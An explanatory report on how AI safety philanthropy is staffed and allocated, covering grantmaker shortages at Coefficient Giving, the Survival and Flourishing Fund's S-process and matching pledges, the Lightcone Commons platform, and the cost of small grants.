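Active grantmaking takes more staff time per dollar because the grantmaker does work that an applicant would otherwise do. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, gave the example of a trustworthy scorecard for AI companies. Before recommending a grant for one, a grantmaker would have to find out what existing scorecards lacked, decide what a better one would measure, and look for someone with enough standing to run it. Most suitable people already have good jobs. The founder may then need help hiring the first staff. Many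 of these efforts end without a grant, and even a successful one may start with a small sum because a new organisation has few staff to pay.

MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a training place for junior grantmakers and gives some idea of their daily work. In active grantmaking, trainees interview outside experts, write assessments of possible projects, and pitch neglected work to people who might do it. In passive grantmaking, they process proposals and draft sections of future calls. The drafting usually involves a long literature review and many conversations.

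A new organisation may be able to use far more money later, and Coefficient Giving thought this could justify the extra labour. It also warned its staff against treating grantees as subcontractors who carry out the funder's plans. In January 2026 it closed the AI governance call, saying it wanted to spend more staff time finding and filling important gaps. It had been pleased with the applications it funded and still expected to spend more on AI governance that year.

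### How much money one grantmaker can give away

A simple formula connects staff time to spending. Let M be the money a funder has available for the year, H the total hours its grantmakers can spend on investigations, h the hours per investigation, a the share of investigations that end in a grant, and g the average grant. Yearly spending, S, is then

S = min(M, (H ÷ h) × a × g)

A grantmaker who works 1,600 hours a year and spends 40 hours on each case can investigate 40 cases. If they approve half of them and give an average of $1.5 million, they make 20 grants totaling $30 million. At that rate, a funder would need about eight grantmakers to give away $250 million in a year.

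Active grantmaking looks poor by this measure. Suppose the same person spends 200 hours on each possible new organisation, a quarter of the attempts succeed, and the first grants average $4 million. The year's work produces two grants worth $8 million in total. To match the passive year, each dollar would have to do 3.75 times as much good. But if each organisation can use $10 million well the following year, renewing both grants would move another $20 million, with 40 hours of work per renewal.

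A funder can also spend more without hiring anyone, by investigating less, approving more or making larger grants. Grant size greatly affects how much a small staff can give away. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time member of staff and has made more than 150 grants since September 2023, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The fund says it has raised more than $30 million, and it has given away an estimated $47 million, according to a Manifund database. These figures suggest an average grant of very roughly $200,000 to $300,000. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one new organisation, Resolution, where Geoffrey Irving leads research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. That is slightly more than Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave away in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

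That team's record also suggests that 40 hours per case may be too high an estimate. Late in 2025 it had only three grant investigators. If they had done all the work, each would have made at least 67 grants. In a 1,600-hour year, that is fewer than 24 hours per grant, including any time spent on rejected proposals.

### What the staffing figures show

Hazell estimated that there were 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers for AI safety, but he spent only about 20 minutes on the estimate and said he had low confidence in it. It covered only people who investigate and recommend grants. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raised it to about 70 to 90.

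In November 2026, Manifund used a different method and counted 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams. It estimated 75 full-time staff after adding a share of those in operations, communications and partnerships. Its estimates for 13 funders add up to about 140. This total includes administrators and software engineers but leaves out the part-time evaluators who make many decisions at two of the funders. Hazell's range is still a reasonable guess at the number of full-time investigators, although it may now be a little low.

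If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. Muehlhauser told possible applicants that they would probably move more than $30 million in their first year at Coefficient Giving, and plausibly more than $100 million. The first figure is close to the average, but the second would require some very large grants.

The best evidence that more grantmakers lead to more good grants comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. Mendel reported that the team's headcount tripled in a year, while its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team thought impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If it was right, the smaller team had been missing many good projects, and the extra staff had done much more than fund projects that barely met the bar.

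That conclusion depends on the team's judgement of its own grants, most of which were too recent to have produced results. The extra staff were also only one of the changes that year. Early in 2025, Coefficient Giving published a detailed call for technical research and simplified the approval process for it. It gave the call some of the credit for the growth, which was from $46 million to $157 million by its final figures. A larger team could handle more replies to the call, but these figures can't show what that team would have achieved without the call.

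Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have met the bar turned down or left waiting because there were too few people to evaluate them. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to academics and independent researchers. It says on its *Grantmaking* page that, because its evaluation capacity is limited, it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. This saves FAR.AI a lot of reading, but a student in Ines's position, whose supervisor works on something else, might not know anyone who could nominate her.

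In September 2026, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main constraint on doing more, even though its AI commitments were on course to almost triple that year. Its commitments could grow despite this constraint partly because it made larger grants. Most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

### The argument of May 2026

In his May recruitment post, Muehlhauser wrote that when Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, the millions of dollars that person would have granted usually went unspent for another year. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, replied that he found this puzzling and named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. Three of them, Palisade, Apollo and METR, study what AI systems can do and how they might go wrong. The other two are MATS, which trains researchers,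 and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

Alexander had also worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its part-time evaluators investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars, partly on the common-sense judgement that an organisation seems good and needs money. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this was easy and worked, and that the fund should stop if it was so hard that the fund was doing more harm than good.

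Muehlhauser would not discuss the five organisations individually, but he gave several reasons why a good organisation might still need money:

- It may be trying to get more of its income from donors other than Coefficient Giving.
- Its plans for extra money may be useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It may have found uses for more money since its last grant, and grantmakers can't check every grantee again every few months.
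- It may be waiting in the queue for an investigation.

Muehlhauser added that Alexander's information could also be out of date if a large grant had just gone through. Another reader, Julia Wise, pointed out that almost all of the five had received money from Coefficient Giving, most of them within the past year.

This reply explains how Coefficient Giving could be short of grantmakers while good organisations were short of money, but it gives less support to the claim that money sat idle for lack of staff. More grantmakers would clear the queue and check on existing grantees more often, but they couldn't help organisations that needed a funder other than Good Ventures or whose plans were too weak to meet the bar. Muehlhauser did not say how common each reason was. A commenter called Larks suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each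 applicant, so that the fund could concentrate on the organisations that Coefficient Giving liked but could not get to.

Muehlhauser replied to the point about part-time evaluators that his new colleagues would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund almost always responds to applications. He also knew of unfavourable information about some of the fund's grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices. These are good reasons to doubt that temporary evaluators could replace the people he wanted to hire, but Coefficient Giving could presumably also use temporary evaluators to work through its queue of applications. Another commenter, David T, noted that funders in other fields commonly use outside reviewers this way, though he thought independent AI specialists might be harder to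 find.

Alexander's argument leaves out the middle possibility that quick evaluation works well for organisations with a public record and badly for unknown ones. Moskovitz seems to think quick evaluation works well enough for some of his money. According to Manifund, he is providing about $29 million of the $63 million that the fund's part-time evaluators recommended in its main round of 2026.

Marcus Abramovitch, who chooses grants on Manifund's website, doubted that there was a shortage. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 on grantmaking, or 28 workers for every grantmaker. If organisations averaged ten people, each grantmaker would handle only about three organisations, many of which would need little more than a renewal. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker posting as cb replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the estimate should count the people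 who could be working in the field if they had funding.

Neither number is conclusive, because grantmakers also have to read the proposals they reject, and many grants go to individuals or small academic projects. At three organisations per grantmaker, the technical team could not have made 200 grants in a year. Abramovitch later made the stronger point that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to work on projects themselves.

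The researcher Aaron Scher made a similar argument in July. He thought Coefficient Giving had plenty of money but too few strong applicants, so extra people to read applications would achieve little. The value of new grantmakers would then depend on whether active grantmaking worked, and Scher had not seen enough evidence that it did. Buhl, another commenter, had some experience helping new organisations start and was also doubtful. Buhl thought it was usually better to found one organisation than to persuade other people to found two, because a vision is hard to pass on and the most capable founders are already busy.

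Active grantmaking has had successes, including MATS, which began as a student side project with a $250,000 grant. Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive examples he knew of were too sensitive to describe in public. This may well be true, especially in government policy, but it means outsiders can't judge how often active grantmaking succeeds or how much staff time the failures take.

Buhl also asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly. Hazell replied in June that AI safety funders already seemed to demand less rigour than a year earlier, and in September Coefficient Giving announced shorter investigations. Another commenter in the thread argued for care, citing the organisation's early grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked terrible in hindsight.

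### Why the jobs are hard to fill

When Coefficient Giving offered Mendel a job on its technical team, it told him that it had no other candidates left. The team wants people who could succeed as researchers, but Mendel found that most of them would rather do research. People who know the field well tend to have settled jobs already. Some strong researchers are also poor candidates, because a grantmaker has to judge people as well as ideas and cover many subjects, most of them in little depth.

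Pay also makes recruiting difficult. Some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit think they could do about as much good in a safety job at a large AI company, where they might earn millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving does not intend to match those salaries, but in March it was considering changes that would make its own more competitive.

Funders also hesitate to give a new grantmaker much independence, because a busy manager can't easily check a grantmaker's judgment of an applicant without repeating some of the investigation. Research is easier to check, since a colleague can review a paper before anyone outside sees it. Hazell thought this caution was reasonable, but that Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly.

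Alexander asked why so many able young people couldn't fill the gap. Hazell answered that the scarcest people were relatively senior ones, with perhaps six or more years of experience, who could manage others and build teams. Alexander took this to be a requirement for grantmakers in general, and a dispute followed. He complained that organisations appealed desperately for help and then turned away thousands of clever people who had put a lot of effort into applying.

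Hazell and Muehlhauser both said grantmakers did not need to be senior. Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired straight out of university or around the time of graduate school, who had directed large sums in grants within 18 months. Jenna Parr, another reader, added that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. Beginners can do the job, but they need managers, so a lack of experienced people also limits how many beginners a funder can hire.

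Alexander's complaint about recruitment was still partly justified. Coefficient Giving wanted to hire at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists in its spring round, and it extended the deadline because it had too few applications. In June, a rejected applicant posted an email in which Coefficient Giving said that more than 1,500 people had applied. The candidates who stood out had experience in AI safety, biosecurity or a similar field, proposed good projects, and reasoned well about uncertain outcomes in a short test. Apparently too few of the applicants had that background.

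Several people asked why Coefficient Giving didn't accept slightly weaker candidates when the alternative was to leave money unspent. Muehlhauser's main answer was that managers' time was scarce too. As a rough example, suppose a new grantmaker moves $30 million that would otherwise sit idle, but does 20% less good per dollar than a stronger colleague. Those grants are worth as much as $24 million of the colleague's. If supervising the recruit takes 400 hours from a manager who could have moved $30 million in 1,600 hours, the manager makes $7.5 million less in grants, and the recruit is still well worth hiring. The answer changes if the recruit needs several times as much supervision or backs projects that do harm. Mendel expected his team to lower its hiring bar slightly, but feared that lowering it a lot would do gradual damage over many years. He admitted that the team might be striking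 the wrong balance.

In mid-October, Manifund found no open jobs on Coefficient Giving's careers page, a month after the organisation had said it was hiring aggressively. It may have filled its posts, or its managers may have had as many new people as they could train.

Other proposals would bring in evaluators without first making them full-time employees. Peter Slattery, who had discussed the problem with Coefficient Giving's staff, suggested letting more people make very small grants, then giving larger budgets to those who chose well. He also suggested recruiting people with good forecasting records. One critic, replying to Mendel's post, had a list of about ten experienced researchers who might make good grantmakers. Many did not want to give up research but were interested in having a budget to distribute. The critic's main concern was that most existing grantmakers lacked a deep enough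 technical understanding of the hardest alignment problems to recognise the projects that might help, and that adding more people with the same background wouldn't change this.

### AI tools in evaluation

AI can already do some of the reading and writing in an investigation. Staff at Coefficient Giving have begun to share instructions that help Claude write up grants and calculate cost-effectiveness. The organisation also automatically filters out some submissions to Project Tailwind, its call for people who want to found ambitious AI safety organisations. According to Manifund, these include proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI and proposals that appear to be AI-generated. AI therefore also adds to grantmakers' work, because it makes plausible-looking applications easy to produce.

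Manifund built a more ambitious tool called Manival. A donor chooses criteria, such as the team's expertise or the soundness of its plan. One AI system then searches the web for evidence and gives a score and a reason for each criterion, and another combines the results into an overall evaluation. Manifund expected Manival to be most useful for finding projects that deserved a closer look. An early user tried it on a familiar applicant and was surprised by the low score. Manival had taken off points because it found no information about the team's background, which was in fact extensive. This user caught the mistake, but a donor who didn't know the applicant might have passed over them.

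AI can also help check old grants, a job that is easy to put off when new proposals are waiting. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes how Manifund used Claude to look back through the grants its regrantors had made.

In *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, FutureSearch tries to predict a grant's results before a donor gives. For the AI Futures Project, it had its AI estimate whether official bodies would cite the group's work at least twice, counting only work published after 1 August 2026. That cutoff excluded the group's two best-known publications, which made success less likely. For a programme at the Foresight Institute, the AI took into account that the 2026 participants would produce work with or without the grant. This is the right comparison for measuring counterfactual impact, and an enthusiastic donor can easily forget it. Donors will also be able to check such forecasts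 later, but a target based on official citations leaves out private conversations that change policy.

Much of what grantmakers learn is also private. Muehlhauser counted access to confidential information about grantees as one of Coefficient Giving's main advantages, and a program that searches the web can't find out what a former colleague would say about Ines on the phone. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced plans for a public database of AI safety projects with signals about which ones to trust. The database could spare evaluators from repeating one another's work, but people who know an applicant's weaknesses may be reluctant to describe them there because the applicant could read what they wrote.

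## How several funders and evaluators divide one budget

A donor with $10 million and no time to investigate can let one foundation choose the grants, but will then share that foundation's blind spots. Asking several evaluators reduces this risk. They will disagree, though, and someone has to turn their disagreement into grant amounts. A majority vote would favour projects that nobody minds over one that a single well-informed person thinks is outstanding. Giving each evaluator a separate budget would protect unusual choices, but two evaluators might both fund the same project, or each leave it to the other.

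### BERI's grants programme

Jaan Tallinn, who has financed the main attempts to solve this problem, began with a simpler arrangement. In December 2017 he gave about $5 million to a grants programme run by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which is better known for giving researchers administrative help. BERI had opened the programme that September, and its first two grants were $100,000 each to the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

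Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists some of the grants that followed. In January 2018 BERI gave $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, to help it buy a permanent venue. Soon afterwards BERI gave it another $100,000 to develop a new version of LessWrong, and gave $5,000 to the organisers of an academic symposium. Tallinn was relying on one organisation's judgement, much as Good Ventures relies on Coefficient Giving.

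The Survival and Flourishing Fund held its first round at the end of 2019, with several evaluators and a new method for combining their views. The fund calls this method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Andrew Critch, who had run BERI, helped develop it.

### The S-process step by step

Suppose Ines applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for money for her nonprofit. Her application goes first to the fund's "Speculators", who each have a budget to spend as they choose. Any of them can make her a speculation grant, a quick early grant that the Speculator expects the main round to endorse later. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* counted about 40 Speculators in February 2025, with a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start.

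A speculation grant also guarantees Ines a place in the main round. An evaluator can add an applicant without a speculation grant, but over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. If the main round recommends more than Ines has already received, the fund pays her the difference. If it recommends less, she keeps what she has. In 2025 the forecasting website Metaculus had a speculation grant of $65,000 and a final recommendation of $750,000, so it was due another $685,000. The Center for AI Safety had a speculation grant of $433,911 and a final recommendation of $289,000, so it was due nothing more.

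The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses its main round to check the Speculators' early grants. It raises or lowers each Speculator's budget according to how valuable their grants are later judged to be. The fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warned that the early grants might not fit its long-term vision, since individuals choose them rather than a committee.

Next, six to twelve evaluators study the applications. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how valuable each additional dollar would be. In 2021, evaluators defined the curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between.

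Take an evaluator with $400,000 to allocate and two applicants. Ines's nonprofit gets x thousand dollars, and a group that screens orders for dangerous synthetic DNA gets y thousand. The evaluator values a further dollar at

Ines: 10 − x/50

DNA screening: 8 − y/100

The units are arbitrary, since only the comparison matters. Ines's first dollar is worth 10, so the first $100,000 all goes to her. By then another dollar to her is worth 8, the same as the screening group's first. After that her value falls twice as fast as the group's, so keeping the two equal means giving the group $2 for every $1 she gets. The remaining $300,000 splits into $100,000 for Ines and $200,000 for the group. Each ends up with $200,000, where

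10 − 200/50 = 8 − 200/100 = 6

The last dollar has to be equally valuable in both places, because otherwise the evaluator could do better by moving it. Moving $10,000 from Ines to the screening group at this point would replace dollars worth 6.1 on average with dollars worth 5.95. Ines's first dollar is the best one available, but the even split still produces 25% more value than giving her everything.

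When there are several evaluators, the software has them take turns allocating money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In 2021, each turn allocated $1,000. On each turn, the money goes to the applicant that the evaluator values most at that point, taking into account what the others have already given.

Suppose a second evaluator agrees with the first about DNA screening but thinks Ines's project is worthless, and each controls $200,000. The second evaluator gives everything to the screening group. The first then sees less need to add to the group's total and gives everything to Ines. The screening group and Ines again receive $200,000 each. If the evaluators had averaged their curves, Ines would have received only $50,000.

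The fund intends this, because it wants to back projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are not. In 2025 it also added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's. This recommender directed $3.58 million. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, presumably because many evaluators thought well of FAR.AI but few put it first.

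Tallinn uses the same reasoning to decide how much money each evaluator controls. For each evaluator, he draws a curve showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct each additional dollar. The software simulates different ways of dividing the money, so he can see what an evaluator would do with $1 million or $3 million before assigning it. The evaluators don't know their budgets in advance, so the curves they draw themselves need to make sense for both small and large sums.

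Meanwhile they read one another's notes, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves. They finalise their figures at the end of the last meeting. Tallinn can then make adjustments and can fund something the process did not recommend.

### Results from 2019 to 2026

The table adds up the totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and later figures for 2025 and 2026. It also adds together the estimates for years with more than one round.

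| Year | Estimate before the round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, last quarter | $1M to $2M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | $3.3M to $4.5M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | $17M to $22M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | $13M to $18M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | $19M to $31M | $42.3M |
| 2024 | $6M to $19M | $24.0M |
| 2025 | $10M to $20M | $34.9M |
| 2026, main round only | $14M to $28M | $63M |

In every year except 2021, the total met or exceeded the top of the estimated range. This can happen because the funder doesn't set the final budget until it has seen the evaluators' findings. It also means that applicants can't plan around the estimate.

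Other funders have sometimes joined Tallinn. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb did so in late 2021, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, and the Future of Life Institute did in 2023. The 2023 total also includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a faster programme that Oliver Habryka helped to run. Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong.

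Lightspeed aimed to answer within 60 days. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* also announced "venture grants" for urgent cases, which Speculators could pay at once from their existing budgets. Tallinn was the largest funder of both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and many of the same people applied to both. The organisers settled the Lightspeed amounts first and took them into account in the Fund's round, to avoid paying twice for the same work. The Fund's evaluators then recommended $9.16 million, near the bottom of the estimate for that half of the year.

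In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators recommended $34.33 million, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The total in the table is slightly higher because some speculation grants exceeded the final recommendations. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, six evaluators worked on a main track, three on a "Freedom" track about preventing concentrations of power, and three on a "Fairness" track about using AI to help people with little power. The fund had expected each of the smaller tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million. The Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the main track, and the Fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million.

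Evaluators could fund applicants outside their own track, and often did. Across all tracks, applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million, those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million, and those aimed at neither received $18.91 million. The tracks brought in more kinds of evaluator but did not reserve money for particular subjects.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Besides its three-track main round, it announced separate rounds of $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement", with results expected by the end of November. According to Manifund, the main round alone recommended $63 million, and even the $34 million that did not come from Moskovitz was more than the fund had expected.

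### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund began to offer some of its money as matching pledges. Tallinn promises an organisation up to a set sum and pays it as outside donations arrive, until a deadline. The organisation chooses the deadline and a matching rate from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. Pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million. The fund hoped they would encourage other donors and make its grantees less dependent on it.

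Applicants who accepted a pledge received a higher score, because the algorithm took into account what the outside money would achieve. A little arithmetic shows why the rate matters. If the rate is r, each dollar from Tallinn comes with 1/r outside dollars, so the organisation receives

1 + 1/r

dollars in total. At a rate of 1 this is $2, and at a rate of 0.25 it is $5. FAR.AI chose 0.25 for a pledge of $719,000, so it had to raise almost $2.9 million by the end of September 2026 to claim the full amount. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3 and needed only $90,000 to claim $270,000.

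But outside money should raise the score only if it would not have gone to equally good work anyway. Let c be the fraction of outside money that meets this test, and r the rate. Each dollar from Tallinn then brings 1 + c/r dollars to good work. At a rate of 0.25, this is $5 if all the outside money meets the test, but $1.40 if only a tenth does. An established organisation that already raises several million dollars a year can meet the condition without finding any new donors, so a low rate may be most attractive to organisations for which c is small.

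It is doubtful that evaluators have made this correction. Zach, a main-track evaluator in 2026, wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the organisers explained the details of matching only at the end. He expected that several colleagues had left the settings at their defaults and that the resulting recommendations would not reflect their views.

### Lightcone Commons

In July, *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform that opens a version of the S-process to other donors. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can take part if Habryka trusts them with applicants' information. Donors see the applications and most of the evaluations before committing any money.

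The announcement describes "funding orders" instead of curves. A funder might want to support one project until another dollar to it is no better than the first dollar to a second project, then support both until a third becomes equally good, and so on until the money runs out. Evaluators make funding orders too. Funders can include evaluators as well as projects in their own orders, leaving part or all of the choice to people they trust.

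When two funders want to support the same project, they split the amount both are willing to give in proportion to their total budgets, and the keener funder pays the rest. Suppose one is willing to fund Ines up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. If their budgets are equal, each pays $50,000 of the first $100,000 and the keener funder adds the last $50,000, bringing its total to $100,000. If the less keen funder has a budget of $6 million and the keener one has $2 million, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 of the first $100,000. The keener funder again adds the last $50,000, so each pays $75,000 in total.

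This rule reduces the temptation to wait for someone else to pay, but does not remove it. If the less keen funder hid any interest in Ines, the other would pay the full $150,000. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) acknowledged that people could game the system to some extent, but thought that others would notice. The funders can see one another's changes, and the round ends only when everyone has approved their own final list. Anyone who then fails to pay within two months cannot join later rounds.

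Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%, with lower fees for very large donors. On Ines's $150,000, the fees would be $3,000 for evaluators and $4,500 for the platform, on top of the grant. The platform's fee covers legal checks, contracts and payment. Lightcone Commons can pay individuals and will provide a charitable home for their work if necessary, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires independent researchers to find a charity to receive their money.

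Habryka also dropped several of the older fund's rules. Applicants don't need a speculation grant, and evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about. Matching pledges get no special boost, so evaluators must judge how much the outside money is worth. In the comments, a recipient of a matching pledge welcomed this change, saying that much matched money would have been given anyway. The commenter added that it would be odd for a grant from Coefficient Giving to count as the outside match for other money from Moskovitz.

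Rounds are planned for every three months. Applications for the first closed on 23 August. Its recommendations are due around 23 October, and those from the second around 23 January 2027. Habryka hoped to move to monthly rounds after that. For urgent cases, a funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives Ines $10,000 and she is recommended for money in the next round, the first $10,000 of it refills the budget.

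Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. In July, the tentative list of funders added up to about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz, about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and money from two anonymous donors. Tallinn's money was conditional on $10 million from others. Without Moskovitz, the others would have given about $9.3 million, too little to meet that condition, so his withdrawal could have cost the round more than 60% of its money.

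### What the method demands of evaluators and applicants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators for 30 hours of work, but the two who have written about the 2026 round, Zach and Mowshowitz, both found that it took much longer. One early task was to score 150 to 200 applications from 0 to 4 in an hour, which allows at most 24 seconds per application. Zach thought he had not read a single application in full. Mowshowitz felt short of time even though it was his fourth round and he already knew many of the applicants. He did not think anyone could keep track of more than 200 applications at once.

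Hasty mistakes matter more when the software turns an evaluator's curves directly into dollars, and colleagues would find subtle ones harder to spot. Zach noticed that an experienced colleague had drawn every curve to give no value to money beyond the first $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after Zach objected. Another evaluator from the round thought he might be the colleague Zach meant. He said the figure had made more sense in context, but he agreed with the rest of the criticism.

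Ethan, who runs the process's operator, Survival and Flourishing Corp, replied that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 applications and divided the closer investigations among themselves. The number of applications to skim had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year, so the strain came partly from the process's popularity, which is likely to increase if more donors join.

Applicants wait about five months from the deadline for a decision, although speculation grants fund some of them sooner. Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Zach thought the application form was long enough to deter good projects, while a commenter used to applying for US government medical grants found it easy by comparison. Ethan feared that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. Habryka took the opposite view and required only four sections, on the work, the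 use of the money, the people involved and practical details.

A short application form makes the first sorting more important. Before evaluators see an application, staff at Lightcone Commons give it one or more ratings from one to five stars and check it with an AI-text detector. A commenter asked whether this would steer money towards the staff's own tastes. It could, because evaluators who can skip applications will probably start with the highest-rated ones.

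Zach compared the s-process with an ordinary foundation in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*. A foundation can keep sensitive grants private, assign someone to follow a grantee from year to year, and offer money on condition that an organisation changes its plans. A temporary evaluator who asks for the same change has much less influence, because nobody knows whether that person will have money to direct next year.

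In the replies, someone familiar with the fund disputed the claim that it had no institutional memory. Three to six evaluators usually return each year, and the staff and most of the Speculators stay on. The lack of active grantmaking is a more serious gap. One commenter who had tried it in reproductive genetics said each grant took at least days of work, and more often weeks or months. Few people will do that much work without knowing that the grant will be funded. Speculators have their own budgets, but these are too small for many new organisations.

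Habryka suggested that the method helps donors avoid confidence games. Zach doubted this, because evaluators who compete for a donor's money have at least as much reason as a foundation's staff to say what the donor wants to hear. Habryka answered that rival evaluators criticise one another, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and have reason to present a united front to their donor. Both incentives are real, but criticism is only useful if the critics have looked closely at the same applicant, and in a round with 200 applications they often won't have.

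Even so, Zach and Mowshowitz both think the fund does a lot of good. Zach guessed that it achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* says the fund pays for most of the work that looks really useful. These are all opinions about which grants seemed sensible, and nobody has compared the results of S-process grants with those of a foundation's grants.

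### Evaluators' pay and connections

An evaluator who directs $2 million through Lightcone Commons earns $40,000. A first round takes at least 60 to 80 hours of work, so the pay could be $500 an hour or more. An evaluator who directs $100,000 earns $2,000 for perhaps the same amount of work. The fee doesn't depend on which projects the evaluator chooses, so evaluators have no direct financial reason to prefer one applicant to another. But they earn more if they attract more money, and they earn nothing for advising a donor to wait.

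Holding money back is sometimes right. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators could allocate money to an option called "hold", which returned it to the funders for a later round. According to one of them, any evaluator given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. Good projects are more plentiful now, and donors on Lightcone Commons can decide for themselves when an evaluator is running out of ideas, though donors who joined because they lacked time will find this hard to notice.

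Many evaluators also know one another and the applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, both prominent in the debates about talent and grantmakers, among the 2024 panel. Four of the seven evaluators confirmed for the first round of Lightcone Commons had founded or were running organisations that had received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund, and Habryka himself.

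This is partly unavoidable, because the people who know a small field best usually work in it. In 2021 evaluators had to declare conflicts of interest, stay out of discussions about the organisations concerned, and let others decide whether to fund them. Such rules can stop evaluators from funding their own employers, but they do little about a shared idea of a promising project, which could lead every evaluator to overlook the same outsider.

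Inviting different evaluators is only a partial remedy because the funder decides how much money to route through each person. The Fairness track in 2025 included researchers from outside the usual circle, but its evaluators had about $600,000 each to allocate, compared with an average of $4.7 million for the Freedom evaluators. Donors on Lightcone Commons can bring their own evaluators, so the range of views there will depend heavily on who the donors are.

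### Projects that some evaluators think harmful

A method that needs only one enthusiast will sometimes fund a project that everybody else considers dangerous. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of 12 evaluators has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them backs it is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic favours good projects that are hard to recognise. If each evaluator has only a 20% chance of seeing the merit of an unusual idea, the chance that at least one does is about 93%. Real evaluators talk to one another, so their mistakes are not independent, and a good argument in a meeting may stop a bad grant. Whether it is worth accepting more bad grants to fund more good projects depends on how much damage the worst projects could do. A useless workshop wastes some money,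 but funding ten good projects can't undo research that helps someone build a dangerous pathogen.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets evaluators object publicly to a grant but not veto it. One asterisk beside a grant means one evaluator disowns it, and two mean at least two do. In 2025 the company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000 despite having two asterisks. Tallinn could still have stopped the grant by refusing to pay.

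On Lightcone Commons, no funder or evaluator can block another funder's grant. Habryka wanted people who strongly disagree to be able to use the same platform, and a veto would let any of them block the others' projects. He can refuse to send a grant through the platform's own nonprofit or company, but the donor can still pay the recipient directly and owes the platform the same 3%.

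## Small and fast grants to individuals and new projects

As a student, Ines needed only a six-month stipend, perhaps $30,000. Most of the field's money is given in much larger grants. In 2025, the average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $26,000 on Manifund's website.

### Why large funders neglect small grants

Investigating a $10,000 proposal costs far more than a hundredth of what it costs to investigate a $1 million one. Someone still has to read it, find out whether the applicant can do the work, carry out legal checks and arrange payment. Let c be the cost of evaluating one application, p the fraction of applicants who receive money, and g the average grant. For each dollar it gives away, the funder spends this much on evaluation:

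c ÷ (p × g)

Suppose a funder spends $2,000 evaluating each application and accepts one in five. It then spends $10,000 on evaluation per award, which is 100% of a $10,000 grant but only 1% of a $1 million grant. To bring that cost down to 10% of the smaller grant, the funder would have to spend $200 per application, enough for two hours of work at $100 an hour.

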